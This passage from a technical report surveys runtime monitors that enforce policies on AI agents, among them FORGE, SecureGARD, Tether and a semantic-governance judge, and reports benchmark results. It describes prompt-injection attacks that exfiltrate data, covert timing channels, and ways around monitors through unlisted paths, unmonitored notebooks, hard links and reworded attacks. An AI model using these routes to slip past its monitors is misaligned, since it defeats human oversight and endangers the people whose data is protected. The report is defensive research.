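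The judge also checks whether the call fits what the user asked for. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's example of a finance agent that reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never requested it. An ontology-based system that permitted the agent to delete drafts would have to establish whether anyone wanted each deletion, which it cannot determine from the tool call.

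A judge that reads English could also detect a child's diagnosis in the body of an email, which the clinic's enforcement point would miss if it checked only attachments. The judge needs no ontology, and the clinic's privacy officer could read and correct every rule.

In return, the clinic would lose predictability. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, so the same email might pass one day and fail the next. An administrator also couldn't use a reasoner to check whether two rules overlap. The judge also has limited access to facts. If a rule depends on the date of an earnings announcement, Google advises putting that date in the agent's instructions. Another of Google's sample rules allows shipping only to addresses that have already been validated. The judge has to determine from the conversation whether an address was validated,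 and the conversation may include an email falsely claiming that it was.

Complete mediation is as important here as in the older systems. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets failOpen to false, which blocks calls when the judge is unavailable. But the gateway sends the judge only traffic to web paths that an administrator has listed. If the clinic switches to a model provider whose path is not on the list, the judge gives no verdict and failOpen has no effect. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive a few words at a time. Administrators can detect unlisted paths in the gateway's request log, because the entries for those requests don't include the judge. They can also run the system in a trial mode that records verdicts without blocking calls, which would help the clinic see how often the judge's verdicts are inconsistent.

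Google recommends using the judge alongside other controls. The clinic could require each email to pass both the ontology-based rules, which check the attachments and recipients, and the judge, which checks the text and the user's intention. The judge could then mistakenly block a lawful email, but it could not let through one that the formal rules forbid.

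## Rules that depend on earlier events

The clinic lets its agent read patients' records, which it needs to prepare claims, and email a supplier about a late delivery. Suppose the agent reads file 4471 and then mentions a child's chemotherapy in the body of an email to the supplier. Because there is no attachment, the enforcement point reports an ordinary message to an external party, and the decision point allows it. Each action was acceptable on the facts supplied, and the leak is visible only when both are considered together. A language model acting as judge might notice the word "chemotherapy", but it would be less likely to notice a date or dosage from the record that looks harmless by itself.

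### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps in an agent's run its path. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes the agent A, its path so far P, its proposed action s\*, and a shared state Σ that holds facts about all the organisation's agents. It returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

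Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt makes some paths less likely but doesn't block any, so it isn't a policy in this sense. The clinic's rules so far fall between access control and the full function because they use the details of the action and facts from other systems, such as an open claim, but don't use the path.

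The shared state matters when no single agent's path contains the breach. Suppose the clinic gives one agent a research file in which numbers replace patients' names, and another agent the list that matches those numbers to names. Each agent is allowed to hold its own file, but an agent with both could identify every patient. A policy can prevent this only if somebody records which agent has seen which file.

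A path may have thousands of steps, but the monitor seldom has to reread it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved something, and the number of steps taken.

Poorly chosen values can undermine a rule. For example, one sample policy blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path contains a human approval. If a receptionist approved a letter about parking, the policy would then allow every later email in the same task, including one about chemotherapy.

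Treating the results as probabilities also causes problems. Another sample policy divides the highest sensitivity level read by the maximum level, so an external email sent after reading a file at level 3 out of 5 scores 0.6, but nothing suggests that 60% of such emails break a rule. To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues use the formula v = 1 − ∏(1 − π), which treats the policies as independent. If two policies each returned 0.6 because of the same file, the combined score would be 0.84, even though the second policy added no information. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to return only 0 or 1, which avoids both problems. Their paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no experiments.

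### The event graph in FORGE

A rule against emailing outsiders after reading a record is too broad if "after" refers only to time. The clinic's laboratory agent might open file 4471 a minute before the reception agent emails a plumber. If the two agents have exchanged nothing, the file can't have influenced the email. A better rule would use *provenance*, information about which earlier events may have influenced an action.

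Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records provenance as a graph. Its nodes are events: messages, tool calls and the results that tools return. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. The graph represents a relation called *happens-before*, which has three sources:

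- Events that the same agent, user or tool produces follow one another in order.
- A message comes before anything its recipient does after receiving it.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any event that uses it.

If one event happens before a second and the second before a third, the first also happens before the third. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, like the laboratory agent's reading and the reception agent's email.

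Taken literally, the first of these sources links too many events. The clinic's records system is a single tool, so a staff rota it returned to the reception agent would count as influenced by the medical file it had returned earlier to the laboratory agent. FORGE's implementation is narrower because it draws arrows to each new event only from the events that the new event consumed.

The policies are in Datalog, the simple logic language that also inspired Rego. Palumbo and colleagues use this one to stop an attacker from extracting secrets:

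```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so the label passes along a chain of any length. If the rule checked only three steps back, an attacker could evade it by adding a fourth. The next two rules pass along a second label, for secrets, in the same way. The last rule denies any external message that has both labels.

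In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The run has seven events.

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Has a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the document | No | No |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read it | No | No |
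| v3 | The file system returns the document, with the hidden instruction | Yes | No |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool to read a sensitive internal file | Yes | No |
| v5 | The file system returns that file | Yes | Yes |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an external address | Yes | Yes |

The monitor starts with the facts that v3 is untrusted input, v5 is sensitive input and v6 is an external send. The second rule gives Tainted(v6) because v6 depends on v3, and the fourth gives HasSecret(v6) because v6 depends on v5. The last rule then gives Deny(v6), and FORGE blocks the email before it is sent, without the monitor having to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack.

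An ontology can express the same prohibition. OWL lets an author declare a relation transitive, so that a reasoner follows it along chains of any length. If dependsOn is transitive, the forbidden class is:

ToxicSend ≡ ExternalSend ⊓ ∃dependsOn.UntrustedInput ⊓ ∃dependsOn.SensitiveInput

OWL has more difficulty with another of FORGE's rules, which denies a protected call if its history contains no approval. Datalog uses closed-world reasoning, so it treats an unrecorded approval as absent, which is the safe assumption here. A clinic that already divides the work between an ontology and Rego could run this test in Rego.

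### How far the labels spread

The rule against toxic sends would stop the clinic's billing agent from doing its main job. The agent reads an insurer's email, which is untrusted because an outsider wrote it, then opens file 4471 and replies with a claim. The monitor blocks the reply because it is external, tainted and based on a secret. In FORGE, a denial overrides any permission, so the clinic would have to write an exception for open claims into the denial itself.

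The labels spread widely because the monitor can't determine which parts of a conversation a language model used. FORGE assumes each message from the model depends on every message in the history it received. Once a conversation contains one outsider's email and one medical record, every external email later sent from that conversation has both labels. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because extra arrows only cause extra blocking, while a missing arrow can hide a leak.

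They also wrote a finer policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and where its destination came from. With it, the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as under a strict information-flow policy. Under a similar policy, the clinic could release a claim whose address came from the billing system, even if an outsider's text was in the conversation. This would protect the choice of recipient but not the claim's contents, since the outsider's text could still lead the agent to include more of the record than the claim needs.

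Provenance also makes rules about approval more exact. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a group of agents that look for drug side effects. An agent may query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels only if the query depends on an approval given to that same agent in the same session. In another application, a programming agent may publish code only if security scans ran after its latest edits and covered them. The clinic could similarly require a doctor to approve a letter after the agent's last change to it.

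FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and on what Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation, meaning that the facts supplied to the policy correctly describe the relevant events and their dependencies. Those facts must also arrive in time. If an agent reads a record and immediately sends an email, the policy engine might receive the email request before the report of the read. FORGE therefore holds the request until the engine has received every event the email depends on. Waiting doesn't help, however, if FORGE never records the event. If one agent writes a diagnosis in a shared notebook that the monitor doesn't cover, and another agent reads it there, the second agent's email will have no label.

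### Requirements in SecureGARD

Where FORGE's rules concern what may have influenced an action, those in SecureGARD mostly concern what must be true before the action can run. Xiong and colleagues give its ontology four relations between actions and states. For a clinic that wants a doctor to approve each letter, they might be used like this:

- requires(SendLetter, Approved)
- establishes(ApproveLetter, Approved)
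- invalidates(EditLetter, Approved)
- observes(LookUpContact, VerifiedRecipient)

Before an action runs, the system subtracts the states it has verified from the states the action requires:

Missing = Required \ Verified

The verdict is *forbidden* if the action falls outside the execution boundary, which the system derives from the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the sources of the arguments. Within the boundary, the verdict is *waiting* if something is missing and *ready* otherwise. After an action succeeds, the system removes the states it invalidates, then adds the states it establishes and any that the action's structured result confirms. Listing a state under "observes" means only that the action could confirm it, so a contact lookup that finds nobody adds no verified recipient.

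The third relation solves the problem of the receptionist's approval. If sending a letter also invalidates its approval, each approval covers one letter.

The earlier example of Dora and the payroll file uses all three verdicts:

1. The agent proposes to send payroll.pdf to the attacker's address. The call lacks a verified recipient, so it is waiting.
2. The system stores the call and the missing requirement in a record of the task's progress. The observes relation identifies a contact lookup as a way to obtain the evidence.
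3. The agent proposes the lookup. This call has to pass the same checks, and it is ready, so it runs.
4. The lookup returns a different address for Dora. The system then judges the original call again and finds it forbidden.

Even if the lookup had found a matching address, the system would have rechecked the call before releasing it. The middle verdict is useful because many blocked calls are merely premature. With only "allow" and "deny", the system would have rejected a legitimate request to write to Dora until someone thought to look her up.

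The four relations are better suited to requiring approvals than to preventing leaks. An action can require that a state is present but not that it is absent, so the clinic can't directly write "no external email if the agent has read a record". It could instead start each task in a state called NoRecordsRead, which external emails require and reading a record invalidates. This would block the right emails but give the wrong verdict. A blocked email would be treated as waiting for a state that nothing can restore, and the agent would waste its remaining attempts trying to recover. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their relations don't yet cover more complex dependencies over time or between actions.

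Some of SecureGARD's requirements come from a language model, which proposes them from records of training runs before deployment. A reasoner checks each proposal for contradictions, and a separate set of runs can rule it out. The system accepts a new requirement only with evidence that the action fails without a certain state and succeeds with it. Such evidence could show that a meeting room must be free before an agent can book it, but it could hardly show that an email recipient must be verified, because an email to an unverified address still goes out. People will therefore probably have to supply the requirements that matter most for security.

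### Labels that follow the data in Tether

The two systems described so far work best with tools whose effects somebody has declared. An agent that can run commands on a computer may do many things in a single script, and the text of the command doesn't always reveal them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. The monitor records the program's requests to the operating system and holds any outgoing network traffic. It then uses these records to infer abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows all of them, the monitor makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

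In the paper's main example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor has to allow the first and deny the second.

Tether does this by attaching a label to each file and another to the agent's context, meaning whatever the language model has read. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, T for the label of the context, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. In simplified form, the rules are:

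- After the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- After it copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f).
- After it writes to g from its context, σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T.
- It may upload f to an unapproved site only if T ⊔ σ(f) is "public".

In the example, copying changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive", so the last rule blocks the second upload. The label would remain through any number of intermediate copies. Copying doesn't change T, because the contents never reach the language model. The clinic's agent could therefore move file 4471 to an archive and still send a price list to a supplier, but after reading the file it could send neither the file nor the price list.

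The verified part of Tether is its policy and the rules for updating labels, both written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven statements about the policy, including that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if the context contained none at the start. The proofs cover any sequence of permitted actions, however long. A proof by induction can establish this by showing that the statement holds at the start and that no permitted action can make it false, whereas testing can't cover infinitely many sequences. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them.

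The proofs don't cover the step from the operating system's records to abstract actions. When Sistla and colleagues had a hostile agent attack an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attacks succeeded.

That step also has to make cautious assumptions. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. Searching the whole disk opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks its later actions.

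On runs in which it could trace every action, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. The second figure makes Tether look somewhat better than it should, because Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much. They also judged that checking over a fifth of the runs they analysed in each benchmark would require understanding content. For example, an agent might insert malicious code in a file it has permission to edit, and no label would show anything wrong.

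When clinic staff remove everything that identifies a patient from a record, the new file should get a lower label. Tether has no action for this because Sistla and colleagues didn't need one for their tests, but it would be easy to add. The clinic would have to reserve the action for staff, because an attacker who controlled the agent could otherwise lower the label on file 4471 and send it.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

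Some of the difficulties with these systems would remain however well somebody built them. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
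3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*. If P(τ) means that the run τ obeys the rule, the second condition is that ¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ.

The clinic's rule against emailing outsiders after reading a record is a safety property, and one of Schneider's examples is almost the same. His monitor for "no Send after FileRead" needs only two states, however long the program runs. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" the first time the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. Schneider warns that the rule works only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on history fall within the class Schneider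 described.

A monitor can't enforce every rule that meets the three conditions. A fifteen-day reporting deadline meets them, for example, but halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

Other rules fail the second condition. Suppose the clinic requires every disclosure to have an entry in the register by the end of the run. The run breaks the rule when the agent sends the email, but complies again once the agent makes the entry. A monitor that can only halt the agent has no good moment to do so. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, proved that a monitor can enforce any property of finite runs if it can also hold back actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor withholds the agent's actions until the run as a whole obeys the rule, then releases them together. In their example, a customer takes apples and pays for them, and neither action takes effect until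 the customer has done both. The clinic's monitor could likewise hold the email until the agent has made the entry.

This result depends on what counts as enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, under which the monitor must release each action of a lawful run before it considers the next. Under this standard, if the agent may attempt actions in any order, even a monitor that can edit the run enforces only safety properties. The stricter standard is the right one when the agent needs the result of one action to perform the next. For example, if the email asks the insurer for a reference number that belongs in the register, the agent can't make the entry while the monitor is holding the email, because the insurer can't reply until it receives it.

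Editing does not help enforce rules that fail the first condition. Suppose the clinic requires that outsiders learn nothing about a patient's test results from the agent's emails. A hijacked agent could order supplies on Thursday if a test is positive and on Friday if it is negative. Each run contains only an ordinary order. The leak comes from the difference between the two runs, but a monitor observes only the one that happens.

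Clarkson and Schneider named requirements of this kind *hyperproperties* in 2008. A property specifies which runs are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are. Their examples include secure information flow and service level agreements. If the clinic promised to answer patients within an hour on average, no single slow reply would break the promise. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reports that researchers have since developed several logics for stating such requirements and algorithms for checking them. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't precisely guarantee hyperproperties.

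FORGE and Tether can still restrict the flow of information by enforcing a safety property stricter than the requirement. If the agent can't email any outsider after reading a test result, it can't signal the result by choosing the day of an order. Schneider points out that adding restrictions never causes a breach of an enforceable rule, though it may forbid lawful runs or, in the extreme case, everything. The clinic's exception for insurance claims allows some of those lawful runs again, but it also lets a hijacked agent signal a test result to an insurer by choosing the day it sends a genuine claim.

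## Testing policies on working agents

A monitor can enforce all its rules perfectly and still be useless to the clinic if it also blocks the claims and letters the agent is there to send. Checking for this requires running the agent on realistic tasks, with and without the rules, and counting the outcomes.

### What to measure

A useful test reports several numbers:

- violations, meaning actions that took effect although the policy forbade them
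- the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached
- the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attacker
- wrongful denials, meaning lawful actions that the monitor blocked
- the delay and the extra cost

Security results mean little without task completion rates. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside. No attack on it succeeded, but the agent completed none of its tasks.

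Wrongful denials are the hardest to count because somebody has to judge each blocked action. A rough substitute is to count all denials in runs without an attacker, where each denial is either wrongful or a response to the agent's own mistake.

### The benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks set in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, paired with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and planted text tells it to send money to the attacker. Ordinary program code then checks the accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because the planted text might hijack that model too.

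AgentDojo's tasks are short, and an agent can usually plan them from the request alone. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 that require the agent to change its plan along the way. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 attack cases and 60 tasks, all of which require such changes. It also includes helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first, so the agent can't ignore everything it reads. However, Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so a defence that pauses for approval might do better in a real office than on AgentDyn.

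τ²-Bench has no attacker. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave an agent a company's written policy and had a second language model play the customer. The customer may want something that the policy forbids, such as a refund. In the airline and retail tasks, the score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

### SecureGARD: no successful attacks, fewer completed tasks

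SecureGARD checks tool calls against an OWL ontology of actions and the states they require. Xiong and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and the prompt-injection part of ASB, a benchmark of simpler, single-step tasks. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the newer Qwen3.8-Flash. Each cell in the table gives the result without a defence, then with SecureGARD.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attacker | Tasks completed under attack |
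|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% | 37.3% → 61.6% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% | 69.9% → 69.8% |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% | 37.7% → 32.5% |
| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5% → 0% | 23.7% → 35.3% | 14.8% → 22.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% | 35.7% → 22.5% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% | 69.6% → 21.2% |

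With SecureGARD, no attack succeeded in any of the six settings, but in five of them SecureGARD reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when not under attack. The drop was largest on AgentDyn, where GPT-4o-mini went from 28 completed tasks to 12, and Qwen3.8-Flash from 44 to 16. Qwen3.8-Flash therefore lost more than half of its completed tasks, although only 2.2% of these attacks had succeeded against it without SecureGARD.

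The first row is the most favourable to SecureGARD. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini completed far more tasks with it than without it, presumably because a hijacked agent often fails to do what the user asked. Judged only by completed tasks, SecureGARD would be worth using in that setting if attackers targeted more than about a quarter of runs. A clinic's agent would surely be attacked less often than that, so whether SecureGARD is worth using there depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

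The 58.8% may also be slightly high. Xiong and colleagues reserved half of AgentDojo's tasks for testing, but they report repeated runs on all 97, including those from which SecureGARD learned some of its requirements. The agent completed between 55.7% and 58.8% of the tasks in four such runs.

### How much the ontology contributed

SecureGARD consults an ontology and also edits what tools return before the language model reads it. Xiong and colleagues found that it had edited tool output in 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs (88.3%). The agent then proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs. Without any defence, attacks had succeeded in more than a quarter of runs. Most attacks therefore seem to have failed before any action that served the attacker reached the decision point.

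The decision point rejected or postponed such an action in 13 runs. In 26 runs at least one of these actions went ahead, but the attacker did not achieve the whole goal in any of them. Some goals take several steps, so an attacker can get one action through and still fail.

Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the ontology's reasoning about states, attack success rose from zero to 0.21% (one run in 477), while task completion under attack fell by 10.7 percentage points, so this part of the ontology did more to keep the agent working than to stop attackers. Attack success rose most, to 1.7% (eight runs), when they removed a rule against changing anything that the user's request didn't call for. That rule is in the ontology, but it needs no class hierarchy, and an author could write it in Datalog if another program supplied the judgement about the request.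 They didn't test a version without the editing of tool results, which would best show what the ontology adds.

The strongest evidence for the ontology comes from ASB. Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on ASB with and without 24 requirements it had learned from AgentDojo runs. The requirements cut attack success from 4.3% to zero, while task completion without an attacker fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Because ASB played no part in the learning, the requirements must have applied to tools that were new to the system, which shared action classes make possible. However, SecureGARD without the learned requirements had already cut attack success from 49.1% to 4.3%. Attaching the same 24 requirements to each ASB tool by hand would probably also have stopped the remaining attacks.

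A direct test would enforce the same rules twice, once with an ontology and once with plain lists. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) made a related comparison, but it tested agents' answers to business questions rather than enforcement. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the average scores out of 1 were 0.58 with no background information, 0.83 with eight paragraphs of plain text, and 0.77 with a structured ontology from the same source as the text. Both kinds of background helped, but the difference between them was not statistically significant on any of the four measures. The ontology had a significant advantage over the text only with a smaller model, Gemma 4, and only in keeping answers suited to the agent's role.

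Claude Sonnet 4 also assigned these scores, so it was grading its own answers. Even so, the result suggests that any safety gained from subclass links comes from a reasoner applying them, not from a language model reading them.

### FORGE on AgentDojo

FORGE uses Datalog rules about provenance and has no OWL ontology. Palumbo and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, an older model, on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, and ran each test five times. Half of the tests also used a simple precaution built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

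| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attacker | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| Repeating the request | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Repeating the request, and a tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Repeating the request, and FORGE's provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Repeating the request, and FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

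Repeating the request is simple, reduces successful attacks, and helps the agent finish its work. The tool filter is nearly as simple. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and chooses which tools the agent may use. Replacing this filter with FORGE's provenance rules would prevent about two more successful attacks per hundred attacked runs, but the agent would fail about eleven more tasks per hundred runs without an attacker. A clinic might accept that tradeoff for an agent that handles medical records, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

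FORGE's attack success rate of 0.9%, or 43 successes in 4,745 attacked runs, understates how many attacks it blocked. In 33 of the 43, AgentDojo counted an attempted action as a success even though FORGE had blocked it. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final reply to the user, which FORGE could not block because it checks tool calls, not replies. Only these ten attacks had their intended effect, a rate of 0.2%.

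The loss of usefulness came from runs in which the rules denied an action. Of the 485 runs without an attacker, 151 contained at least one denial under the provenance rules, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. The strict information-flow rules produced denials in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in ten of them. Most of these denials were presumably wrongful, and the agent seldom found another way to do the task.

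Denials also account for much of the delay. FORGE's provenance rules lengthened the median run by about 6% but the average run by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, because a minority of runs took much longer. In those runs, the agent probably kept trying after a denial.

### Why rules helped with airline tasks

FORGE made agents more successful on τ²-Bench. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's written airline and retail policies into Datalog and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with four attempts at each task. Agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. Overall success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

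Retail success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. That difference is too small to mean much, since the simulated customer made a critical error in 12% of the retail conversations that Barres and colleagues examined.

The airline gain came from the tasks on which FORGE intervened. Across three models and 50 tasks, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and task. The success rate on those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, the success rate was 84.8% both with and without FORGE.

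In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight because it was booked by accident, which the airline doesn't accept as a reason. When the agent objects, the customer changes the reason to "change of plans". If the booking doesn't qualify on other grounds, an agent that cancels it leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task. If FORGE blocks the cancellation and explains why, the agent can refuse the customer and pass. FORGE blocked something in 68 airline conversations, and 52 of them (76%) ended in success, compared with 24% of the AgentDojo runs that contained a denial and no attacker.

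The difference lies in how closely the rules match the task. The airline's written policy determines what FORGE blocks and largely determines what counts as success, so a blocked action is usually one that would have failed the task anyway. In AgentDojo, success means doing what the user asked, and FORGE has to infer from an action's history whether the user wanted it. When it infers wrongly, it often blocks an action that the task requires.

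A clinic would have rules of both sorts. Requiring every claim in an email to match an open claim in the billing system is like an airline rule, and would probably improve the agent's work, because an email that fails the check is probably a mistake. Forbidding the agent to email outsiders after it has read an outsider's message is more like the AgentDojo rules, and would probably hinder the agent, because answering such messages is part of its job.

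An agent can complete a task and still violate the policy. The retail policy requires agents to verify a customer's identity before looking up products. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail conversations run without FORGE and found 32 product lookups made before verification. These occurred in 17 conversations, 13 of which received full marks because the database ended up correct. A clinic that judged its agent by whether insurers paid the claims would miss violations in the same way.

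Palumbo and colleagues counted violations in their test of agents that look for drug side effects. Without FORGE, the agents queried the Food and Drug Administration's drug labels 40 times in 15 runs without the required approval. With FORGE, they never queried the labels without approval. All 15 answers were correct with and without it. But the agents could get approval by asking for it repeatedly, so the test shows that they can follow a procedure but doesn't show whether the procedure would keep out an agent that should have no access.

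FORGE's median policy decision on τ²-Bench took less than a millisecond. The median task time rose by less than 7%, and the average language model bill rose by less than 4%. The drug agents took about 13% longer on average because they had to seek approval and try again after each denial.

### What zero successful attacks can prove

If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the runs are independent, then the probability of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

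p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 477 | 0.63% |
| 1,908 | 0.16% |

The first row applies to a small experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, in which a planted document told an agent to send secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent with only a written warning in its prompt sent the plans in all five runs, and an agent under FORGE never did. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the experiment shows that FORGE helped. But five runs are far too few to show that an agent under FORGE is safe, because an attack that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time.

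The second row applies to SecureGARD's attacked runs on AgentDojo. Xiong and colleagues repeated the 477 runs with three more random seeds, for a total of 1,908 runs, and again saw no successful attacks. The bound of 0.16% would be valid only if the repetitions were independent, but they used the same 477 cases. The repetitions show that the result wasn't luck, but not how SecureGARD would handle a new attack.

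Even the 477 cases are not fully independent, because AgentDojo combines many user tasks with few attackers' goals, only 27 in its first version. If the goal alone decided whether an attack succeeded, 27 goals would count as 27 runs, and the upper bound would be about 10%. The appropriate upper bound lies between 0.63% and about 10%.

A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At 0.63%, an attacker who sent the clinic's agent a hundred independent malicious emails would have a 47% chance that at least one worked.

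### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the benchmark, but a determined attacker would try something else. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence against any single attack is extremely easy to build, and they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add attacks aimed at a particular defence.

Small changes in an attack's wording make a large difference to its success. In tests on GPT-4o, an attack that addressed the model by the wrong name succeeded about half as often as one that called it "the model". Using the best of four phrasings for each case raised attack success by about 10 percentage points over the best single phrasing. An attacker who knew that the clinic's system repeated the user's request could also tell the model to ignore any later instructions.

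Newer models create a further problem for fixed tests. Li and colleagues think many of them were trained on AgentDojo's standard attack. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the model was trained on the attack's text. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks in AgentDyn are weak against the latest models.

An attacker who could read the policy would look for actions it allows by mistake. A fixed attack exploited such a gap in FORGE's provenance rules. A user asked for a hotel from 1 to 5 May below a certain price, and the attacker told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The rules didn't check the price, so FORGE allowed the booking in three runs, all without the repeated request.

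A good adaptive test of SecureGARD would vary the planted text until it survived the editing of tool results. Many more hostile actions would then reach the decision point, and the test would measure how many of them the ontology can stop.

### Tests that repeat the policy's mistakes

A test can also miss an error because it comes from the same source as the policy. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes using one ontology to set an agent's permissions and generate its test scenarios. In its example, an agent that checks a financial firm's compliance may report suspicious transactions but not approve loans. This approach saves work and should reveal whether the agent stays within the ontology's limits, but it can't reveal whether those limits are wrong. If the clinic's ontology left out genetic test results, neither the policy nor the tests would cover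 them, and the agent could pass every test and still send a patient's results to a drug company.

Tests must also include actions that the agent should be free to take. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and revised each translation until it matched the model's own verdicts on recorded conversations. On three new tasks, with five attempts at each, two of the translations succeeded in all 15 attempts, but the worst succeeded in only 10. It blocked every cancellation in a task where the customer was entitled to one. The recorded conversations contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched all three verdicts.

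The clinic should therefore ask someone who didn't build the ontology to write some of its test cases. These should include disclosures the agent must not make and lawful requests that look suspicious. A parent's request for a child's record would be a good first case.

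## What the policies fail to cover

A policy, like a test, can include only behaviour that somebody thought of. The *coverage* of a policy is the share of unwanted behaviour that its rules would catch. Nobody can measure it exactly, because that would take a complete list of everything the clinic doesn't want. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for agents' tools, includes a similar warning that rules can give the same verdict every time and still be incomplete.

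### Actions that the check misses

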